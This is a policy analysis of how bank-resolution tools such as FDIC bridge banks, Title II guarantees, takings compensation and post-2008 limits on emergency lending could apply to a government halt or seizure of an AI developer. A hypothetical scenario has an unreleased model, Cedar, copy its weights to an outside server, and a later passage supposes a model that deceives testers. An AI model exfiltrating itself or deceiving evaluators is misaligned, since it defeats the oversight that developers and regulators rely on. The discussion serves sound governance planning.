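In bankruptcy, a failed company's derivatives counterparties can generally cancel their contracts at once and sell the collateral they hold. Title II makes them wait until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day, which is normally Monday after a Friday takeover. If the FDIC moves a contract to the bridge company and notifies the counterparty before then, the counterparty can no longer use the failure as grounds to cancel. The FDIC must move all of a counterparty's derivatives with the failed company or none of them, so it can't keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest.

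Subsidiaries hold nearly all of the largest groups' derivatives, but the parent sometimes guarantees them. Title II stops trading partners from canceling these contracts on the grounds that the parent has failed, as long as the bridge takes over the guarantee by the same deadline or the FDIC protects the partners in another way. A foreign court might not enforce an American statute, so regulators also require the largest groups to write similar pauses into their contracts.

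The law protects most other contracts, such as office leases and software licenses, for longer. For 90 days, nobody can cancel these contracts or repossess the company's property without the FDIC's consent.

### Two bridge banks in March 2023

The FDIC ran two bridge banks under ordinary bank law in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits in about six hours on Thursday, March 9. FDIC (2023), the transcript of a meeting with outside advisers, records that the agency learned how bad the run was only at the end of that day. The bank went into receivership the next morning, shortly after opening for business.

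FDIC staff tried to auction the bank over the weekend. They had about a day to collect the records bidders need, instead of the usual two to three months. The bank's employees were very cooperative, but some of the most promising bidders dropped out, and the few bids were far from acceptable. Staff were also preparing bridge banks for Signature Bank, which failed that Sunday, and for First Republic Bank, which survived the weekend.

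On Monday the two bridge banks opened with all the depositors' money, after the government had decided to protect even uninsured deposits. The FDIC put Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of Fannie Mae, in charge of the Silicon Valley bridge. According to Reg Report's *Bowman banking system remains resilient in wake of SVB, Signature Bank closures* (2023), the agency announced on Tuesday that the failed banks' existing contracts had passed to the bridges and that the other parties must honor them. Flagstar Bank agreed to buy much of Signature's business on March 19, about one week after the bridges opened, and First Citizens agreed to buy Silicon Valley's on March 26, about two weeks after they opened.

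FDIC staff thought the steps they had rehearsed, such as setting up the bridge banks, had gone fairly well. They found it much harder to assemble bidders' records in a day, which they had not practiced.

Keeping customers was harder still. In the speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, the FDIC's current chairman compares a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" because deposits and value drained away after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed (Hill, 2025). The FDIC's receiverships for those two banks and First Republic, which failed in May 2023, took on $273 billion in loans from the Federal Reserve. The penalty interest alone cost about $1 billion.

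Hill would rather sell a failed bank over the weekend and use a bridge bank only if that proves impossible. ICBA's *FDIC's Hill previews proposed updates to resolution planning, assessments* (2026) reports that the FDIC is working on a deposit insurance discount for large banks that show they are ready for such a sale. But some experts quoted in American Banker's *FDIC resolution shift favors speed; critics warn of costs* warn that favoring sales of whole banks could make failures more expensive. A weekend sale wasn't available for Silicon Valley Bank. Its bridge bank cost money but gave buyers two more weeks to study the business.

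### Dividing an AI developer

Applying the bridge to an AI developer is again largely a matter of inference.

Taking over only the parent, an approach called single point of entry, would let a new board give orders throughout the group while customers and suppliers kept their contracts with the same subsidiaries. But this approach keeps the subsidiaries running, and at an AI developer the danger would probably be in one of them. The new board would therefore have to separate the safe work from the dangerous work inside the business.

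| Activity | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|
| Training the suspect model or its successor | Stop, and save the unfinished model securely |
| Staff and automated systems using the suspect model | Stop |
| Customers using the suspect model | Stop |
| Older models that hospitals and businesses rely on | Keep running if they pass safety tests |
| Security staff and custody of the weights | Keep, under the receiver's direct control |
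| Research into what went wrong | Keep, on isolated computers |

The receiver should keep the suspect model's weights and enough security staff to guard them. The weights shouldn't go to the bridge company, because a private buyer may soon own that company.

If the developer were solvent, its bondholders would not have to take losses. The bridge company could take over its debts along with the business, up to the value of the assets it received.

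### One weekend at an imaginary developer

A hypothetical developer has three models. Hospitals use Alder, which is two years old, to draft patient notes. Most other customers use the newer Birch. The company's staff use Cedar, which is unreleased, to write code and help train a successor. An auditor discovers that Cedar has copied part of its weights to an outside server. The government orders the company to stop using Cedar, the managers refuse, and a judge approves a takeover.

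On Friday evening the receiver replaces the managers, disconnects Cedar and pauses the training run. Security staff change the passwords and look for the missing copy. On Saturday engineers move Alder and Birch to computers that Cedar could never reach, using software from before Cedar began writing the company's code. On Sunday outside specialists test both models for the behavior they saw in Cedar. On Monday the bridge company offers customers whichever models passed.

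Before the takeover, the company earned $100 million a month from its Alder model and $400 million from Birch. It spent $900 million a month, including $600 million to rent chips for training. If the receiver cancels those rentals, costs fall to $300 million, and the bridge company has a monthly surplus of $200 million with both models running. Under rules like Title II's, the chip supplier could claim its direct losses from the receiver, but not its lost profits.

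If Birch fails its tests, the bridge loses $200 million a month instead. Running Alder for six months while the hospitals find another supplier would then cost $1.2 billion, unless the receiver could cut other costs.

An AI bridge could accept losing customers more easily than a bank bridge could, because it would lose only their future payments. If it kept an old model running for a few months, until users had moved elsewhere, it would have done its main job even if nobody ever bought the company.

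### Where the division could break down

A weekend may be too short to separate the models, because a developer might train new models and run old ones on the same chips, with the same engineers looking after both. Large banks have had years to prepare for this sort of problem. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve have recommended that subsidiaries providing critical services hold enough money to operate for six months without more help from the parent. At an unprepared developer, the receiver might have to switch everything off and restore the older models one at a time, starting with those that hospitals use. Switching everything off would be disruptive, as it was in June 2026, when, according to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals were among the users of Fable 5.

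Key employees might also leave. At a bank, the FDIC would draw on the bank's own plans for retaining essential people. Hill cautions that a list of key employees in an old plan is less useful than the ability to produce an accurate one when the bank fails. AI researchers may be harder to keep, because the government would have just stopped their project and a rival could offer to let them continue similar work. Paying 200 essential people an extra $1 million each to stay for six months would cost $200 million, a third of one month's training bill in the example. That would probably be worth paying, but it might not persuade people who thought the takeover was wrong.

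Contracts for chips and cloud computing would need something closer to Title II's 90-day rule than its one-day pause, because a data center can't be replaced in a day. The 90-day rule would also stop lenders from repossessing chips that the developer had pledged as collateral. But read literally, it only prevents the other party from ending a contract early. A cloud contract due to expire three weeks after the takeover would apparently still expire, and the supplier could then raise its price or give the capacity to another customer. An AI statute could let the receiver extend essential contracts on their existing terms. Developers could also write such extensions into contracts with foreign suppliers, much as banks have done with derivatives.

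The most serious difficulty is that the older models might share the dangerous model's flaw. A company may reuse training data, methods and safeguards from one model to the next, so a jailbreak that works on Cedar might also work on Alder. This matters less if Alder isn't capable enough to do much harm. But if the flaw is a tendency to deceive testers, passing Sunday's tests would be weak evidence that Alder is safe. Its two years of use in hospitals would be better evidence, but mainly of how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

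The receiver could keep Alder running under restrictions instead of shutting it down. It could cut the model off from the internet, limit it to drafting patient notes, and serve only hospitals whose identity it had checked. Maldonado favors similar partial restrictions when there is no credible risk of catastrophe. They might be acceptable for an old model that does one routine job, even when a newer related model is extremely dangerous.

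## Who must be compensated when the government seizes or halts a company?

Even a well-run takeover leaves some people poorer. Bank law settles most of their claims according to what they would have received if the company had been liquidated. This standard suits a failed company, but for a thriving AI developer it could produce an award of zero. A formula based on the share price could instead produce an award of hundreds of billions of dollars.

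### What each creditor is guaranteed

Title II's no-creditor-worse-off guarantee entitles each creditor to at least what it would have received if the FDIC had not intervened and the company had been liquidated under Chapter 7. Section 5390(d) of the U.S. Code also makes that amount the most a creditor can demand from the FDIC.

Suppose a company owes a supplier $100. The supplier would have received $60 in a liquidation, and the receiver has paid it $55. The receiver owes another $5 but not the remaining $40, which the supplier would have lost in the liquidation.

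The FDIC needs the Treasury secretary's approval to favor some creditors over others. It might pay a software company $90 of a $100 debt to keep essential systems running, while another supplier owed $100 gets $60. That supplier can't demand $90 just because the software company received it, and the FDIC can't pay anyone more than the full debt. A creditor who thinks the FDIC has broken these rules can generally seek money but can't ask a court to stop the FDIC's work as receiver.

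Compensation depends on the $60, which must be estimated because the liquidation never happened. Under Title II the FDIC makes the first estimate itself, and a creditor can dispute it in court. European law requires an independent valuer to make the estimate and protects shareholders as well as creditors. If the valuer finds that any of them did worse than they would have in an ordinary insolvency, the Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay for, makes up the difference. In the example, the fund would pay the $5. The valuer must ignore any government rescue the bank might have received, and can use only facts that people could reasonably have known on the day of the takeover.

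### Banco Popular

On June 7, 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the European Union's agency for failing large banks, took over Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that could no longer pay its debts on time. It wiped out the shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of low-ranking bonds, and transferred the bank to a competitor, Santander. Deloitte, an accounting firm hired by the agency, then spent a year working out what those investors would have received in a liquidation.

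The final decision of the Single Resolution Board (2020) describes how Deloitte modeled liquidations lasting 18 months, three years and seven years, with a best and a worst case for each. The bank's books showed €126.3 billion in assets. A liquidator would have recovered €95.1 billion in the worst case, a hurried sale, and €104.1 billion in the best, a slow one. In all six cases, the investors who had lost everything in the takeover would also have lost everything in a liquidation. Ordinary unsecured creditors, who lost nothing in the takeover, would have lost between 13 and 54 percent of what the bank owed them.

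The agency therefore paid no compensation. Investors had sent in 2,855 sets of comments, and some challenged Deloitte's independence in court. The EU's General Court rejected their case in November 2023, more than six years after the takeover (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023).

The valuation looks fairly robust. Even in the best case, the liquidator would have needed to recover another €3.3 billion before the wiped-out investors received anything. Deloitte also left out the damage that closing one of Spain's main banks would have done to the economy, which would have reduced recoveries further. But the guarantee was easy to meet because liquidating a bank destroys so much value, which here would have been between €22 billion and €31 billion of the assets on the books.

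Santander's own costs were less certain. In *Banco Popular* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people who had sued the bank before the takeover could enforce their claims against Santander. Anyone buying part of a halted AI developer would want to know which lawsuits they were taking on.

### Taking a mine and closing a mine

The US Constitution also sets a minimum. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation," normally the market value, when it takes private property for public use. Seizing a building is plainly a taking, but the law is less clear when the owner keeps the building and may not use it. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that a regulation can be a taking if it goes "too far." Since 1978, judges have generally weighed how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government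 took.

In 1943, during the Second World War, the government seized a coal mine and ran it temporarily to avert a national strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the seizure as a taking. The owner sought compensation for all the mine's losses in that period but was paid only for the loss that government operation had caused, which was the cost of a wage increase.

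The owners of gold mines did worse, receiving no compensation for a wartime shutdown. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days, hoping that their workers would move to mines producing copper and other metals the military needed. The owners kept the mines and machinery, and the order stayed in force until June 1945. A lower court ruled that six companies were owed compensation, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). It reasoned that the government had never taken possession of the mines, the restrictions were temporary, and the owners' losses were a side effect of lawful wartime regulation. The Court did not think it mattered that fewer miners than hoped had moved to the other mines. The government estimated that losing the case could have cost it $30 million to $60 million.

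An order to halt an AI model looks much more like closing the gold mines than like running the coal mine. A receiver who took over the developer would be like the government running the coal mine, and the owners would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

The gold mine case may not protect every halt. The FRONTIER Act puts no limit on renewals, so a court might eventually stop regarding a halt as temporary. The gold was also still in the ground in 1945, whereas a model left idle for almost three years would be close to worthless because rivals would have overtaken it.

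In another way the government's position would be better than it was in 1958, because gold mines weren't dangerous to the public. The Supreme Court has been more willing to excuse the government from paying when the use of the property threatens other people. In 1987 it let Pennsylvania require coal companies to leave some coal underground, without compensation, to keep the buildings above from sinking. A developer would therefore probably lose a claim over a short halt based on good evidence, but it would have a much better chance against a permanent ban based on weak evidence.

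Taking a company's shares would almost certainly require payment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, made this point in June in response to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had argued that AI companies built their wealth on other people's creative work and that the public should reclaim it.

Sharing a company's secrets might also be a taking. xAI has made this argument against a California law that requires AI companies to publish information about their training data. According to Lawfare, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and the company appealed. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, the Institute for Law & AI notes. A model's weights are a much more valuable secret than a summary of its training data, so a receiver who gave the weights to outside testers would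 need strict confidentiality rules.

### A victory worth nothing

The government demanded 79.9 percent of AIG in return for its 2008 rescue loan. The board accepted, with one vote against, because the alternative was bankruptcy. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. About 275,000 other shareholders joined the case.

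The Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (2015) found that the government had committed an illegal exaction, which means taking property without legal authority. Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend to AIG and charge interest, but not to demand ownership in return. The judge, Thomas Wheeler, also thought the government had treated AIG too harshly. The company paid 12 percent interest while other troubled institutions paid about 3.5 percent.

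Yet Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing. To measure their loss, he had to compare what they had with what they would have had if the government had done nothing. AIG would have gone bankrupt, and their shares would probably have become worthless. The government kept its profit on the shares, which he put at $22.7 billion. This result troubled him, because he worried that the government could ignore the legal limits on emergency loans, "knowing that it will never be ordered to pay damages."

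Both sides appealed. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit threw out the finding of an illegal exaction without deciding whether it was correct. The judges held that the claim belonged to AIG, so the shareholders had no right to bring it. AIG's board had already refused to sue. The judges also upheld Wheeler's rejection of a separate claim about a later change to AIG's shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

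Wheeler's way of measuring the loss would help the owners of a profitable AI developer, because their shares would have kept their value if the government had done nothing, at least until the model caused a disaster. But the appeals court's ruling could hurt them badly. If the claim belongs to the company and a government receiver runs the company, the receiver decides whether to sue the government. An AI statute should let the shareholders sue, or leave the old directors in control of that one lawsuit.

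Title II doesn't clearly provide compensation for a company that is wrongly seized. Scott argues that the company probably couldn't sue for violation of its right to due process, because the government would claim immunity. The company might instead argue that the seizure was a taking. The government would presumably reply that Congress had ruled out such a claim by providing only one way to appeal.

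### One company, three bills

A hypothetical developer shows how much the valuation method matters. After subtracting $20 billion of debt, investors value its shares at $280 billion, with $80 billion of that coming from its older products and $200 billion from its new model. Officials then discover that the new model is dangerous and ban it permanently. The shareholders still own the older business, worth $80 billion, so their award is the value of the shares before the ban minus $80 billion.

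There are at least three ways to work out the earlier value:

- **Liquidation.** The company's cash, chips and offices would fetch $35 billion. The engineers and customers would have left before anyone could sell the rest. After repaying the debt, the shareholders would have $15 billion.
- **Market price.** The shares were worth $280 billion the day before the ban.
- **Informed price.** A buyer who knew about the danger would have given the new model a one-in-ten chance of becoming safe enough to sell. That makes it worth $20 billion, and the whole company $100 billion.

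The table also shows what the government would owe if it took the entire company and kept it.

| Baseline | Value of the shares | Award for banning the new model | Award for taking the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | $15 billion | Nothing | $15 billion |
| Informed price | $100 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Market price | $280 billion | $200 billion | $280 billion |

The creditors would be safe in every case, because even a liquidation would cover the $20 billion they had lent. Title II's guarantee would therefore protect people who had lost nothing. The European version includes shareholders, but they would get nothing for the ban, because $80 billion is already more than a liquidation would have paid. Liquidation is a reasonable baseline for a bank that was about to be liquidated, but this developer was not in that position.

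The market price, by contrast, is too high, because it includes $200 billion for a product the company could not safely have sold. Paying that price would also reward concealing the danger, since the price stays high only as long as investors don't know about it.

The informed price seems the fairest of the three. It also makes a mistaken halt expensive. If later tests proved that the new model had been safe, an informed buyer would have paid the full $280 billion, and the award for the ban would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion. This works only if the valuer considers tests run after the ban. The European rule might exclude them, so drafters shouldn't copy that part of it.

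Its weakness is that someone has to guess the chance of making the model safe, and each extra 10 percentage points would add $20 billion to the award. Deloitte could have misvalued Banco Popular by a few billion euros without changing the outcome, but a similar error in valuing this company would change the award.

The choice also matters for a temporary halt. If the new model earned $2 billion a month in profit, a 135-day halt would cost the company about $9 billion. Under the informed price, the company would receive that $9 billion if it could have run the model safely during those months, and nothing if it couldn't have. Neither figure includes later losses from customers who switched to a rival and stayed there.

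### Should the owners be paid?

The practical argument for compensating shareholders is that people resist less when they have less to lose. In the example, the ban cuts the value of the shares by 71 percent. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose about $3.6 million, and so would have a strong reason not to report a problem. The directors would have a similar reason to fight the order in court or to delay until someone had copied the weights.

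Compensation can also be fair. Some halts will turn out to be mistakes, and others will stop a company that followed every rule and discovered a danger nobody had foreseen. Because everyone benefits from the precaution, one group of shareholders arguably shouldn't bear the whole cost.

Having to pay compensation might also discourage officials from misusing the power. The doubts about the government's motives in June 2026 would matter less if an unjustified halt cost the Treasury money. But this restraint is probably weaker than it sounds, because officials would be spending taxpayers' money and might have left office before the government had to pay. Starr's lawsuit, for example, lasted more than six years.

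The main argument against compensation is that it rewards companies for creating the danger. A carmaker that recalls an unsafe car must pay for the recall itself. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will cover the losses, and Massman notes that reducing it is one of Title II's stated purposes.

Suppose a model would cost $10 billion to train and be worth $40 billion if released, and the company believes there is an 80 percent chance that officials will ban it. Without compensation, the project is worth $8 billion on average, less than it costs, so the company drops it. If the government promises to pay the full $40 billion after a ban, the company gets $40 billion either way and goes ahead. A promise meant to help control dangerous models would then lead the company to build one.

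Cost might also stop officials from using the power when they should. The $200 billion award in the example is almost half of what the government paid out under TARP. An official facing a bill that size with incomplete evidence would be tempted to wait for more evidence, which could be disastrous if the model was dangerous.

### Ways to share the cost

These arguments point toward paying some companies more than others. A developer that promptly reported a danger could receive the informed price, and one that hid the danger could receive only what the Constitution requires. Congress can pay more than the Fifth Amendment requires, but not less. Rules like these would encourage reporting and remove most of the reward for recklessness.

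The money could come from a pool funded by frontier developers, much as banks fund deposit insurance. If five developers each contributed $1 billion a year, the pool would hold $20 billion after four years, before any interest. That would cover the informed price in the example but only a tenth of the market price. Companies with weaker safeguards could pay more, but only if someone could measure safeguards reliably, which is harder than measuring a bank's capital.

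The one serious drawback of a pool is that it would let the government halt a company at its competitors' expense. The Treasury should therefore pay when a court finds that officials lacked adequate evidence or broke the law, and the pool should pay when the halt was justified. This would give officials some reason to be careful without making them fear the cost of a well-founded order.

Congress would do best to set the compensation terms in advance. Menon argues that when officials use emergency powers unpredictably, companies can't anticipate how officials will handle the next crisis. Unpredictable compensation would cause the same problem. A developer that knew the terms could buy insurance or borrow against a likely award, and its directors would have less reason to assume the worst when the order came.

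Payment would also have to start quickly, because a halted developer might run out of cash within months. Banco Popular's investors waited almost three years to learn that they would get nothing. The pool could lend the developer enough each month to pay the security staff and the engineers working on a repair, and deduct the loans from any award once the valuer had finished.

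## How did Congress limit the emergency powers of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC after 2008?

The Fed made its 2008 loan to AIG, over which Starr International sued, under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a short paragraph that Congress added in 1932. In 2010 Congress rewrote Section 13(3) so that the Fed could not rescue a single company again. It also narrowed the systemic risk exception, which the FDIC had used to guarantee the debts of banks that were not failing. Officials have since used Section 13(3) in 2020 and both powers in 2023, which gives some evidence about which limits hold in an emergency.

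### Section 13(3) before and after 2010

The old paragraph gave the Fed broad discretion. Under the version on the Federal Reserve's website in August 2008, the Fed could lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in unusual and exigent circumstances if five of its seven governors agreed, the collateral satisfied the regional Reserve Bank, and the borrower could not get enough credit from other banks. The Fed had seldom used this power before 2008. During the crisis it lent to Bear Stearns and AIG and ran broader programs for securities dealers and for the market in companies' short-term debt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*.

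The current text, also on the Federal Reserve's website, keeps those conditions and adds several more.

| | Before July 2010 | Since July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can borrow | Any person or company | Participants in a program with "broad-based eligibility" |
| Rescuing one company | Allowed | No program may exist to help a single company avoid bankruptcy, or to take assets off its books |
| Insolvent borrowers | No rule | Barred |
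| Who must approve | Five Fed governors | Five Fed governors and the Treasury secretary |
| Collateral | Enough to satisfy the Reserve Bank | The same, but the Reserve Bank must assign it a value, and it must be enough to protect taxpayers from losses |
| Reports to Congress | None under this section | Within seven days, then every 30 days |

The seven-day report must name the borrowers, justify the loans and estimate their cost to taxpayers, although the Fed's chair can restrict the names to the leaders of two congressional committees. Fewer than five votes are enough in certain emergencies when governors are unavailable or seats are vacant, according to a footnote in the Federal Register (2015).

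Under this text, the loans to Bear Stearns and AIG would be illegal. A loan to Lehman Brothers would be too, so the argument between Ball and Bernanke could not arise again in the same form. The programs for securities dealers and short-term debt would still be legal. Congress expected Title II to deal with a single failing company.

The ban on lending to insolvent borrowers applies only to those already in bankruptcy, a Title II receivership or a similar proceeding. A bank that owes $100 billion and has assets worth $95 billion at market prices is insolvent in the ordinary sense, but the ban does not cover it if no court or regulator has acted against it yet.

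### At least five borrowers

Congress told the Fed to fill in the details by regulation, which took five years. People who commented on the Fed's first proposal wanted a more specific definition of "broad-based" and a wider definition of insolvency. A group of senators led by David Vitter also objected in August 2014. When the final rule came out, Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, wrote back to the senators that their comments had been helpful and that the Fed had changed the rule to address issues they had raised (Yellen 2015).

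The Federal Reserve's governors approved the emergency lending rule 5–0 on November 30, 2015 (SIFMA, *Federal Reserve Approves Final Rule on 13 (3) Emergency Lending*, 2015). At least five borrowers must be eligible for a program, and the Fed cannot design one to help failing firms, even if there are five or more of them. The rule also treats borrowers as insolvent if they have failed to pay undisputed debts during the previous 90 days, or if the Fed determines that they are insolvent (JD Supra, *Federal Reserve Announces Final Rule on Emergency Lending*). Borrowers must pay a premium interest rate, so they have a reason to stop borrowing once conditions return to normal (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*, 2015).

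The five-firm minimum applies to firms eligible to borrow, so a program open to six similar companies would meet it even if only one was in trouble and the other five never applied. The Fed would still have to avoid designing the program for the troubled company, but counting eligible firms is much easier than proving what a program's designers intended.

Jeb Hensarling, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, complained that the rule left "the door wide open" to more taxpayer-funded bailouts. Vitter and Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed a bill with stricter limits. The law firm White & Case asked instead whether restricting the Fed would make the country more or less stable.

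### The pandemic programs

The new limits had their first serious test in March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy and investors rushed to sell almost everything for cash. On March 17 the Fed announced a program to buy companies' short-term debt, and the next day it announced one to support money market funds. On March 27 the CARES Act gave the Treasury $454 billion to cover losses on Fed programs. By April 9 the Fed was offering up to $2.3 trillion in loans.

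The table shows the most unusual of these programs, together with the one that the Fed created for banks in 2023.

| Program | Announced | Whom it supported | Announced limit | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond programs | March 23, 2020 | Large companies | $750 billion | About $14 billion |
| Main Street lending | April 9, 2020 | Small and mid-sized businesses, later also nonprofits | $600 billion | About $17.5 billion |
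| Municipal lending | April 9, 2020 | States, large cities and counties, some public agencies | $500 billion | More than $6 billion |
| Bank Term Funding Program | March 12, 2023 | Banks and credit unions | None | About $168 billion at its peak |

None of these programs was a rescue of one particular company, but they went further than anything the Fed had done in 2008 because they lent to borrowers such as city governments and furniture makers. Under the statute, emergency lending should provide liquidity "to the financial system," which doesn't usually include such borrowers. A legal objection on that basis was weak, though, because Congress had endorsed this kind of lending in the CARES Act.

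Every state could borrow from the municipal program, which made it broad-based by any count of eligible borrowers, but only Illinois and New York's public transport authority did. Other states could borrow more cheaply from ordinary investors, partly because those investors knew that the Fed would lend if they did not. The small number of borrowers therefore does not make the program a disguised rescue, but a program that officials did intend for two borrowers could also have met the minimum of five eligible borrowers.

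The requirement for the Treasury secretary's approval mattered more. In November 2020, Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to renew the corporate, municipal and Main Street programs. The Fed said publicly that it wanted to keep all its emergency programs, but it had to close those programs around the end of the year.

### How the FDIC came to guarantee healthy banks

The systemic risk exception came out of an earlier banking crisis. In the 1980s regulators often let troubled banks stay open, sometimes with FDIC money, and in many cases the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to close failing banks promptly and by creating both the least-cost rule and the exception to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Cost had previously been only one of several goals the FDIC considered, so even with the exception the agency had less freedom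 than before.

The exception requires two-thirds votes of the FDIC's and the Fed's boards and a decision by the Treasury secretary. Afterwards, the FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on banks, and the secretary must document the decision and notify the responsible congressional committees within three days.

Nobody used the exception until 2008. Officials then approved five uses during 2008 and 2009.

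| Use | What officials approved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | A partial guarantee on $312 billion of its assets, so that Citigroup would buy it | Wells Fargo bought it without FDIC help |
| Citigroup | A partial guarantee on $306 billion of its assets | The guarantee never paid out, and the government received stock and warrants |
| Bank of America | A partial guarantee on $118 billion of assets | The bank paid a fee to cancel it before it was final |
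| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | Guarantees of new bank debt and of some uninsured deposits | The debt guarantees earned money and the deposit guarantees lost money |
| Legacy loans | Partial guarantees for investors who bought old loans | It never got beyond a pilot |

The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program was by far the broadest. Banks were running out of lenders, and even a sound bank with $10 billion of debt due that month might find nobody willing to refinance it. In return for fees, the FDIC guaranteed certain debt that banks issued between October 2008 and October 2009, so lenders no longer had to judge whether the bank could repay them. The program also guaranteed balances above the normal insurance limit in accounts that paid no interest, which businesses and local governments mostly used for payrolls and bills. Every eligible bank took part unless it opted out.

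None of the five involved a bank in receivership. Officials had used an exception to a rule about failed banks to support open banks, including healthy ones. They read the law even more generously than the Treasury had when it used a currency fund to guarantee money market funds. The financial result was about as good, with the program's two halves together earning more than they cost.

Congress ruled out this reading in 2010. The exception now applies only when the FDIC is winding up a failed bank as its receiver. Guarantees of bank debt have a separate procedure. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must find that a "liquidity event" exists, and the Treasury secretary must consent in writing (U.S. Code, 2023). Congress must then approve the program by joint resolution, and the guarantees can go only to solvent banks and their affiliates.

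Congress has given that approval once, in the CARES Act, which approved a debt-guarantee program in advance on the condition that it end by December 31, 2020. The FDIC never set one up. Congress was also approving trillions of dollars in other aid at the time, for an emergency that nobody blamed on banks. It could be much slower to approve guarantees in a crisis that bankers had caused, as the House's rejection of TARP in its first vote suggests.

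### From Wednesday to Sunday

Three years later a run on a few banks tested both powers in one weekend. Silvergate, a California bank that had lost 68 percent of its deposits in the last three months of 2022, announced on Wednesday, March 8, 2023, that it would liquidate itself. The same day Silicon Valley Bank disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold to pay departing depositors. Its chief executive urged clients to "stay calm," which made them withdraw faster, according to *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (Tetrick 2023), an FDIC staff memo written that Sunday.

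After Thursday's run, California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. Shares in Signature Bank's parent fell 23 percent that day, and those of First Republic's parent fell 15 percent. American banks lost more than $100 billion in stock market value in two days. Several banks with large uninsured deposits told regulators that customers were starting to withdraw heavily, and some of these banks could not borrow enough to pay them.

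The banks were all vulnerable because most of their deposits were above the insurance limit. At the end of 2022, the uninsured share was about 88 percent at Silicon Valley Bank, 90 percent at Signature and 68 percent at First Republic. Rising interest rates had also cut the market value of bonds that banks had bought earlier, leaving the industry with $620 billion in unrealized losses. A bank that sold its bonds to meet withdrawals would have to realize its losses, as Silicon Valley Bank had.

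In the memo that went to the FDIC's board on Sunday, Tetrick and his colleagues expected a least-cost resolution to impose large losses on uninsured depositors. They expected depositors elsewhere to respond by withdrawing their own money, which could cause "a wave of bank failures." The memo contains no estimate of how many banks might fail or how much depositors might lose. It lists the two banks that closed that weekend as only the eighteenth and twenty-ninth largest in the country, so the argument depended on how other people would react to their depositors' losses.

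The boards made their recommendations that day. Yellen, by then Treasury secretary, approved both uses of the exception. On Sunday evening the agencies announced that all depositors at the two banks would have their money on Monday.

The FDIC's board added its own requirement that any sale of the banks be approved by another two-thirds vote. Every board member was to see all the bids.

### Where the receivership rule held

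The memo had recommended the same treatment for First Republic, which regulators thought might also close that Sunday. It stayed open, so the FDIC could not use the exception to guarantee its deposits. The FDIC had helped Citigroup while it was open in November 2008, but the 2010 change removed that option. Four days after that Sunday, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic to restore confidence. It still failed on May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase without using the exception.

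It is hard to say whether the rule did harm here. An early guarantee might have saved First Republic, or it might have cost public money and still failed because the bank's losses were too large.

The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program on Sunday for banks that were still open. The program lent for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, which it valued at face value regardless of their market price. A bank could borrow $100 million against bonds with a face value of $100 million and a market value of $85 million. If the bank then failed and had nothing else to repay with, the Fed would be $15 million short. The Treasury set aside $25 billion in case of losses.

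The program easily met the broad-based test, since thousands of banks could use it, but it is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the other limits. The law required collateral that would protect taxpayers, and the Fed accepted collateral worth less than the loan, relying on the borrower's other assets and the Treasury's money to cover the difference. The definition of insolvency did not exclude a bank whose bond losses exceeded its shareholders' entire investment, as long as the bank was still open and paying its debts.

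The premium interest rate did not work as intended either. By January 2024, banks could borrow from the program at about 4.9 percent and leave the money at the Fed, which paid them 5.4 percent. A bank that borrowed $1 billion for a year could earn $5 million without risk. Lending peaked that month, long after the panic had ended. The Fed then raised the rate on new loans and stopped making them on March 11.

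### Who paid for the rescue of depositors

The FDIC estimates that protecting uninsured deposits at the two banks cost $16.7 billion. As the law requires, it recovered this from other banks. It charged the 110 banks that had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits an average of about $152 million each.

The two banks had $231.1 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, so the cost was about 7 cents per uninsured dollar. A startup with $10 million in its account had $9.75 million above the insurance limit and might have lost roughly $700,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher, because many depositors had withdrawn their money before the banks closed. Most of these customers could probably have survived such a loss, but waiting weeks or months for the rest of their money, with salaries due, might have hurt them more.

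The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the decision in 2023 and again in January 2025. In the later review, GAO concluded that the decision had probably prevented further instability, according to the ABA Banking Journal. But GAO warned that protecting all deposits can make banks and depositors less careful, because they may expect the same help next time.

### Do the limits bind?

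Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008 and later the Treasury, have argued since leaving office that the country will again need three tools Congress took away: the Fed's loans to individual companies, the FDIC's guarantees of bank debt and the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds. They have an interest in defending rescues they designed, but the history gives them some support. All three tools helped in 2008, and Congress temporarily restored the two guarantees in March 2020.

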